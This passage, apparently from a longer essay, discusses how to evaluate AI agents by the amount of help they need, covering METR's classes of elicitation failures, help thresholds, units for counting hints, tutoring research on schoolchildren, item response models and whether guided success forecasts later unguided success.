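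Some of the changes would happen without any help. The three tasks GPT-4o gained were Loot Stash, Flag Command and MOTP. In a separate experiment with three unguided attempts per task, it solved Loot Stash but not the other two. An evaluator can measure this by running the unguided level twice and counting how many tasks switch between success and failure. In *Between Spoilers and Guesswork*, at least eight of the 131 tasks must have switched between Luna's two runs without a hint.

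### Spurious and real failures

Some guided scores show what the same model could do in a better scaffold, and others only show what it can do when someone knows the answer. METR (2024) offers a way to tell them apart in its guidelines on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. The aim is to measure what a model could do after a moderate amount of further engineering, without doing all of that engineering first. The guidelines sort failures into three classes:

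- Spurious failures don't reflect the model's underlying ability. A little training, a better scaffold or a bug fix removes them, and the same fix works for almost all other tasks. For example, an agent may submit its answer without checking it even though it has plenty of budget left.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept.
- Tradeoffs have an easy fix for one task that may do harm on others. An agent told to check every step may run out of budget on a long task.

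Evaluators may correct a spurious failure during the final test, either by fixing the fault and rerunning the task or by counting the run as a success. They should try to reduce real failures on a separate set of development tasks, but should not correct those that remain in the final test. They can treat tradeoffs either way.

METR may class a failure caused by missing information as either real or spurious. The failure is spurious if the missing information would fit into one text given with every task, such as today's date or an explanation of the agent's tools. It is real if the agent lacks a fact or hint that applies only to particular tasks. METR always treats failures caused by bugs in the task, including ambiguous instructions, as spurious.

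Under these rules, the missing name `get_annotation` causes a spurious failure, which evaluators may correct. The advice to install all dependencies before running any code is general enough to belong in the CORE-Bench scaffold, and Siegel and colleagues tested it on papers they had not used to write it. The version number for one paper's library is task-specific, as are Cybench's guiding questions. Telling Grok 4.5 not to drop a technique after one bad run would be a tradeoff, because the same advice would make it waste time on bad ideas in other cases.

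The page of advice in *Memphis* mixes the classes. METR counts a habit as spurious if it recurs in the same direction and an attentive person without special knowledge of the task could spot and correct it. Sol's habit of rejecting stands without comparing their price with the whole budget comes close to meeting this test. Not knowing the name of a market in Cairo clearly doesn't meet it, so the full gain of 8.5 lamps is not a fair estimate of the gain from a better general prompt.

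METR calls these recommendations informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that the three classes are distinct. Elsewhere in its guidance, METR warns that evaluators will overestimate the model's abilities if they treat real failures as spurious, and may underestimate them if they miss fixable failures.

A guided score is a reasonable estimate of what an agent could score with better scaffolding if the scaffold could produce the same help without access to the solution. The help also has to work on tasks its writers haven't seen, within a budget a real user might allow. A direct test is to have another model write hints from the task statement and files alone, then compare them with the experts' hints. Suppose an agent scores 20% without help, 30% with general advice, 35% with the other model's hints and 60% with hints from experts who know the solution. Better scaffolding could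 plausibly supply 15 of the 40 points between the unguided score and the score with expert hints. The other 25 depend on what the experts know, at least until a model can write equally good hints.

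## Whether the amount of help needed can measure capability

An evaluator can compare agents by how much help each needs to reach a chosen success rate, instead of by their success rates at a given level of help. An agent that needs less help counts as more capable. The idea comes from testing children. Resing (2013) traces it to Selz, who in 1935 described teaching children to solve problems by giving them the *kleinstmögliche Hilfe*, the least help that gets them to the solution.

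The best argument for this measure is that it can still distinguish between agents when all their unguided scores are close to zero. Suppose agent X solves a typical task once in 100 tries and agent Y once in 1,000. If each agent attempts 40 tasks once, there is a 64% chance that both score zero. If a hint multiplies each agent's odds of success by 20, X will solve about seven tasks and Y about one. EscapeBench's hint counts and DeepMind's bits ranked models that scored zero, or would have scored zero, on their own.

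But the argument assumes that the hint helps X as much as it helps Y. If the hint addressed Y's main weakness and multiplied Y's odds of success by 400, Y would solve about 11 tasks and look like the better agent.

### The help threshold

Let $q$ be the success rate the evaluator requires. The help threshold of model $m$ is the lowest level at which it reaches that rate:

$$L_q(m) = \min\{\,l : s(m,l) \ge q\,\}.$$

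If the score passes $q$ between levels $l$ and $l+1$, the evaluator can interpolate:

$$L_q(m) \approx l + \frac{q - s(m,l)}{s(m,l+1) - s(m,l)}.$$

Here are two invented models on a benchmark with four levels.

| Model | Level 0 (%) | Level 1 (%) | Level 2 (%) | Level 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| B | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 |

With a target of 50%, A's threshold is 2 + (50 − 45)/(70 − 45) = 2.2. The decimal is only useful for ranking A against other models, since a Dockerfile is either supplied or not. B never reaches 50%, so its threshold is above 3, if it exists. A is the better model by this measure, but B solves three times as many tasks without help.

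The two curves cross at about 38%, so the ranking depends on the target.

| Target (%) | A's threshold | B's threshold | Needs less help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.67 | 0 | B |
| 30 | 1.25 | 0 | B |
| 40 | 1.75 | 2 | A |
| 50 | 2.2 | Above 3 | A |

Averaging the scores over the levels hides how the models differ. Both average 37.5%, although one is much better alone and the other is much better with help. Combining the levels into a single score requires weighting them, and the right weights depend on how much help the agent will have in use.

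Curves also cross in practice. In ConvCodeWorld, GPT-4o did better than GPT-4 on the first attempt but worse with all the tests and expert comments. At a target of 50%, GPT-4o needed no help and GPT-4 needed some of the tests. At a target of 70%, GPT-4 needed all the tests, while GPT-4o needed expert comments as well. GPT-4o had reached 69.6% with a novice's comments, so four or five more correct programs out of 1,140 would have lowered the help it needed for the 70% target by one level.

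The ranking of two models also reverses in the corrected version of SciCode, where Claude Opus 4.8 solved more main problems than Gemini 3.5 Flash without the scientific background but fewer with it. In *Memphis*, Opus 5.5 delivered more lamps than Sol without the hint, though the difference is within the noise. With the hint, it delivered about half as many as Sol.

Thresholds are also imprecise. If each of model A's scores comes from 40 tasks, the 95% interval for its threshold runs from about 1.7 to 2.6. Thresholds are even less precise for a flat curve like model B's. B's score rises by only 5 points per level, so with a target of 40%, solving one more or one fewer task moves its threshold by about half a level.

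### Conditions for a usable scale

A model's threshold, the lowest level of help at which it succeeds, can measure capability only if more help makes every model more likely to succeed. Otherwise, a model might succeed at one level and fail at a higher one. A step between levels must also represent the same amount of help in every task. A hint's effect should not depend on who wrote it, every level needs the same budget, and retesting a model should give about the same threshold. Most existing designs fail to meet at least two of these conditions.

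| Design | Success rises with help | Unit | Independent of the writer | Equal budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Nearly always | None | Mostly | Yes, but the advice differs |
| Cybench | No | None | No | No |
| CyberGym | Yes, for GPT-4.1 | None | Mostly | Yes |
| AutoExperiment | Yes | Missing functions | Yes | Yes |
| Speedrunning | No | None | No | Yes, but the prompt differs |
| ConvCodeWorld | Mostly | None | No | Only the limit on rounds |
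| EscapeBench | Not tested | Steps given away | Mostly | No |

AutoExperiment comes closest to measuring capability by the amount of help needed, because its help is a paper's own code, which nobody has to write for the benchmark. CyberGym also does well because its crash reports and fixes already exist, and only the short description at level 1 involves much writing.

DeepSeek V4 Flash's results in *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* suggest that even the layout of a hint may matter a great deal. A threshold would be worthless if layout alone could decide it. An evaluator could check by having two experts independently write hints for the same level and measuring how much the scores differ.

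Repeated attempts can also make useless hints look helpful when the evaluator adds help until the agent succeeds. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving a task and none of the hints change that. If it makes a fresh attempt at each of levels 0 to 3, it has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, and the evaluator will credit most of those successes to a hint. The evaluator can avoid this by running every level the same number of times, including levels above the one where the agent first succeeds, but this gives up the main advantage of testing in sequence, which is being able to stop at the first success.

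### Five ways to count help

The unit determines what an evaluator treats as equal amounts of help.

| Unit | Treated as equal | Where this goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Level number | Every step up the scale | A Dockerfile replaces hours of work, while the finished output after it saves one command |
| Number of hints | Every hint | One hint names a file and another explains the attack |
| Bits | Every choice that would be equally unlikely without the expert | The count includes help on steps the agent could have done alone |
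| Expert minutes | Every minute of a person's time | An expert who knows the answer gives it in seconds |
| Share of the solution disclosed | Every line of the reference solution | One version number can matter more than a hundred lines |

Level numbers are safe if they only name the levels, but interpolating a threshold such as 2.2 treats the distance between two levels as divisible. Hint counts work best when each hint gives away one step, as in EscapeBench. *Dynamic Testing of Instructional Needs* (2025), a study of 66 schoolchildren, recorded the number of hints and also the type of each, which a plain count omits.

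Minutes of expert time are the most useful unit for someone who has to pay for the help, since an agent that needs ten minutes of an engineer's time per task costs less to run than one that needs an hour. But they are a poor measure of the agent, because a slow expert makes the same agent look more dependent. The time to write a hint also differs from the time to deliver it, since one page of notes can be reused in a thousand runs.

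The share of the solution disclosed comes nearest to what the levels are meant to control. An evaluator could measure it with a separate language model, the same one for every hint, by calculating how much the hint raises the probability of the reference solution:

$$D = \log_2 P(\text{solution} \mid \text{task, hint}) - \log_2 P(\text{solution} \mid \text{task}).$$

This would give a naming hint and a full description different values without anyone having to rate them. But it would also give a higher value to a hint that predicts the solution's variable names and layout, and a low value to a hint that leads to a different but equally good solution.

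### Hints and later test scores in schoolchildren

Educational psychologists have tested whether the amount of help learners need predicts how much their scores will rise between a test before instruction and a test after it. In graduated prompting, a learner who gives a wrong answer gets a prewritten hint, then a more explicit one, and so on. Campione and Brown (1985), in *Dynamic assessment*, were among the researchers who compared this method's predictions with those of ordinary tests. Feng and Heffernan report in *Can We Get Better Assessment From A Tutoring System* that the correlation with those gains was 0.45 for an ordinary ability score and 0.60 for the score based on hints. Squaring these correlations shows that the ability score accounted for 20% of the variation in gains and the hint score for 36%.

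Larger studies used ASSISTments, an online system that gives mathematics problems to pupils aged about 13 to 16. A pupil who has trouble with a problem can get hints or work through three to five smaller questions. In *Addressing The Assessment Challenge In An Online System*, Feng, Heffernan and Koedinger (2009) used records from the system to predict pupils' scores on the state mathematics test. Measures of how much assistance pupils needed, used alone, predicted the scores better than results on the main problems alone.

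The comparison was not quite fair, because the pupils had spent extra time on the assisted part. Feng and Heffernan therefore repeated it, counting 40 minutes of work in both conditions. One prediction used only the share of main problems that a pupil got right, and the other could also use the records of assistance.

| | 2004–05 | 2005–06 |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 628 | 764 |
| Main problems in 40 minutes, no assistance | 22 | 31 |
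| Main problems in 40 minutes, with assistance | 11 | 13 |
| Variation explained, main problems only (%) | 17.4 | 37.7 |
| Variation explained, assistance included (%) | 24.0 | 42.6 |

The records of assistance improved the prediction even though pupils completed at most half as many problems. But for pupils whose scores were not used to build the first year's model, the average error fell only from 9.01 to 8.70 points, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.10). All the pupils used the tutoring system, and the researchers only simulated the unassisted condition, by ignoring the time and answers from the assisted part.

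The hints also contributed less than this summary suggests. In the first year, the most important predictor was the share of the smaller questions that a pupil answered correctly, followed by the share of main problems answered correctly and the number completed. The average number of hints came fourth, and each extra hint per question lowered the predicted score by 2.6 points. In the second year, the number of attempts replaced the number of hints in the model. For agents, this supports Cybench's subtask score at least as much as a count of hints.

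Some of what makes this work for pupils may not hold for AI models:

- A pupil is the same learner in September and in May. A model with fixed weights doesn't keep what it learned from a hint, and its successor is a different model trained on other data.
- Pupils ask for hints mostly when they are stuck, while an agent may never ask or may ask about everything, which is why HiL-Bench scores the questions separately.
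- The prediction formula for 2004–05 had four predictors and 628 pupils. Benchmarks usually test fewer than 20 models, many of them from the same companies, so a formula with four predictors would mostly fit noise.
- Teachers know the common mistakes of 13-year-olds and can write hints for them. Models make different mistakes from one another, as Sol and Opus did with the lamp stands.

Researchers haven't settled how general the ability to use help is, even in people. Doerfler, Golke and Artelt discuss whether feedback during a reading test reveals a learning ability that is specific to reading. If the ability to use help is specific to a subject, an agent's help threshold on security challenges is a poor predictor of how much help it needs with data analysis.

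### Help as a shift in difficulty

Test designers often use item response theory, a family of statistical models in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Help fits in as a third term. For model $m$, task $j$ and assistance level $l$,

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta_m - d_j + h_l), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\theta_m$ is ability, $d_j$ is difficulty and $h_l$ is the amount by which the help lowers the difficulty, with $h_0 = 0$. A hint with $h = 3$ multiplies the odds of success by $e^3$, or about 20, as in the example of agents X and Y. An evaluator could estimate $h$ from models that score well above zero at both levels, then use it to infer unguided rates too low to observe. Y's success rate of 2% with the hint would imply the correct 0.1% without it.

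In this model, the agents' curves cannot cross. The agent with the higher ability is ahead on every task at every level, so it has a lower help threshold for any target. The help threshold then ranks agents in the same order as the unguided score, and its only advantage is that it can still rank them when their unguided scores are all zero. When the two rankings disagree beyond chance, as they do for A and B, help isn't shifting the difficulty by the same amount for both agents. From level 0 to level 3, A's log-odds rise by 3.0 and B's by 0.6.

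Cui and Sachan (2025), in *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*, let the benefit of help vary. Their tests used single questions, not agents, and the help consisted of worked examples placed before the question. Eight LLaMA models answered grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K and judged the stance of texts in EZStance. The statistical model is

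$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\boldsymbol{\theta}_m \cdot \boldsymbol{\alpha}_j - d_j + g\,\boldsymbol{\theta}^c_m \cdot \boldsymbol{\alpha}^c_j),$$

with $g = 1$ if the model gets examples and $g = 0$ if not. The first product measures how well the model's skills match what the question requires. The last one measures how much this model gains from examples on this question. Each language model therefore has two sets of abilities, one for answering alone and one for using help.

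When the language models had examples, the statistical model with the extra term ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any version without it. Its ROC-AUC was 0.821 on GSM8K and 0.662 on EZStance, compared with 0.770 and 0.631 for the best version without the term. Adding the same $h$ to every guided answer would not change their order, so a uniform shift would do no better than the versions without the term. The results therefore count against a uniform shift, though only the new version was trained on answers given with help, which may account for some of its lead.

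Cui and Sachan also sorted the questions by whether a model solved them alone, only with examples, or not at all. For each pair of models, they measured overlap as the number of shared questions divided by the size of the smaller set. On GSM8K, the overlap averaged 84% for questions solved alone and 58% for those solved only with examples, which suggests that examples help different models with different questions. Part of this gap arises because larger sets overlap more by chance. The method also used the known answer to pick examples separately for each model, so two models could get different help with the same question.

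With a more ordinary way of choosing examples, help sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones, on up to 14% of GSM8K questions and 18% of EZStance questions. For LLaMA-3-70B, these losses outweighed the gains. A term for the effect of help must therefore allow negative values.

Nobody seems to have published a fit of this kind for agents at graded assistance levels. CyberGym would suit it well because it has more than 1,500 tasks and four cumulative levels, but someone would have to run perhaps ten models at all four levels. A fit would show whether one $h$ per level is good enough, and therefore whether a single help threshold per model makes sense.

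### Guided success as a forecast

If agents usually succeed at tasks with help shortly before they succeed without it, guided scores would give early warning of unaided success. This would be valuable even if the amount of help needed failed as a general measure of capability.

There seems to be no published test of this on agents. Cybench would have been a natural place for one, since Stanford CRFM published results by task with and without guidance in 2024, and Anthropic's models later solved all 35 of the tasks they attempted. But the later scores are totals, which don't show the order in which the tasks were solved. For example, they don't show whether MOTP, which GPT-4o solved only with guidance, was among the next tasks solved without it or was solved much later.

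A close match between total scores does not show that a guided score predicts later unguided scores. On CORE-Bench in 2024, GPT-4o scored 58% with a Dockerfile and 21% without one. About a year later, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% without one. That is close to GPT-4o's guided score, but any unguided score that rises from 21% to 95% passes 58% along the way. A useful forecast would need to include a date or the specific tasks that models will solve without help.

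A proper test would start with the tasks that an older model failed alone. Suppose there are 30, and the older model solved eight of them when given guiding questions. The next model, without guidance, solves five of those eight and four of the other 22. If guided success had no connection with later success, at least five of the nine solved tasks would come from those eight about 3% of the time.

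But such a result could mean that the eight tasks were easier. The forecast has to be more accurate than predictors that are easier to obtain, such as how long people take or how many other models solve the task. It also has to be more accurate than a forecast from a second unguided run, because some guided successes, perhaps including one of GPT-4o's gains on Cybench, are lucky second attempts.

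The nearest evidence comes from a training experiment by Cui and Sachan, who fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model on GSM8K problems for five passes through the data and tracked its loss on each problem. Problems the model could solve alone had the lowest loss, those it could solve only with examples came next, and those it couldn't solve either way had the highest. Starting with the problems predicted to gain most from examples also gave faster and usually better results than training in random order. So for this small model, the problems it could solve with help were easier to learn than those it couldn't solve even with help. This gives the idea some support, but the experiment followed one model training on the same problems, whereas a forecast for agents would have to hold from one model to its successor.

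### Unguided success and human time

Critics of the help threshold can point to two simpler measures. One is unguided success, which directly shows what an agent does alone and requires no hints, experts or theory of how help works. With enough attempts, it can distinguish even agents whose success rates are near zero. With 25 attempts at each of the 40 tasks, or 1,000 in total, agent X would succeed about ten times and agent Y about once.

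The other measure is the time a skilled person needs for a task. An evaluator collects tasks that take from a few minutes to many hours and finds the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The method is like the help threshold, but it increases the length of the task instead of reducing the help. Time is a much better unit, since two hours is twice one hour in every field, and a person can understand the result without reading the hints. The method also comes closer to measuring autonomy, because the agent gets no guidance in any run.

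A defender of graded help can reply that 1,000 attempts are practical for short puzzles but not for *Memphis* or the speedrun, where a single run takes hours. The time a human needs also depends on who is timed, and it is an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for an agent. Trying old versions of a library one by one in CORE-Bench is slow but easy, whereas an expert may take a minute or a day to find the insight that solves a cryptography challenge. If an agent fails every task that takes humans more than four hours, its time score does not show whether it lacks facts, loses track of its plan or can't read a figure.

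This reply justifies testing with help, but not using the least amount of help as the score. The unguided score and the human-time measure are better for judging whether an agent could act alone, if some scores are above zero. For an agent that will work with people, its success rate with the help it will actually have is more useful than the lowest level of help at which it would reach 50%. A company whose database has good documentation should look at BIRD scores with the external knowledge, and a security team worried about attackers who study published fixes should look at level 3 of CyberGym.
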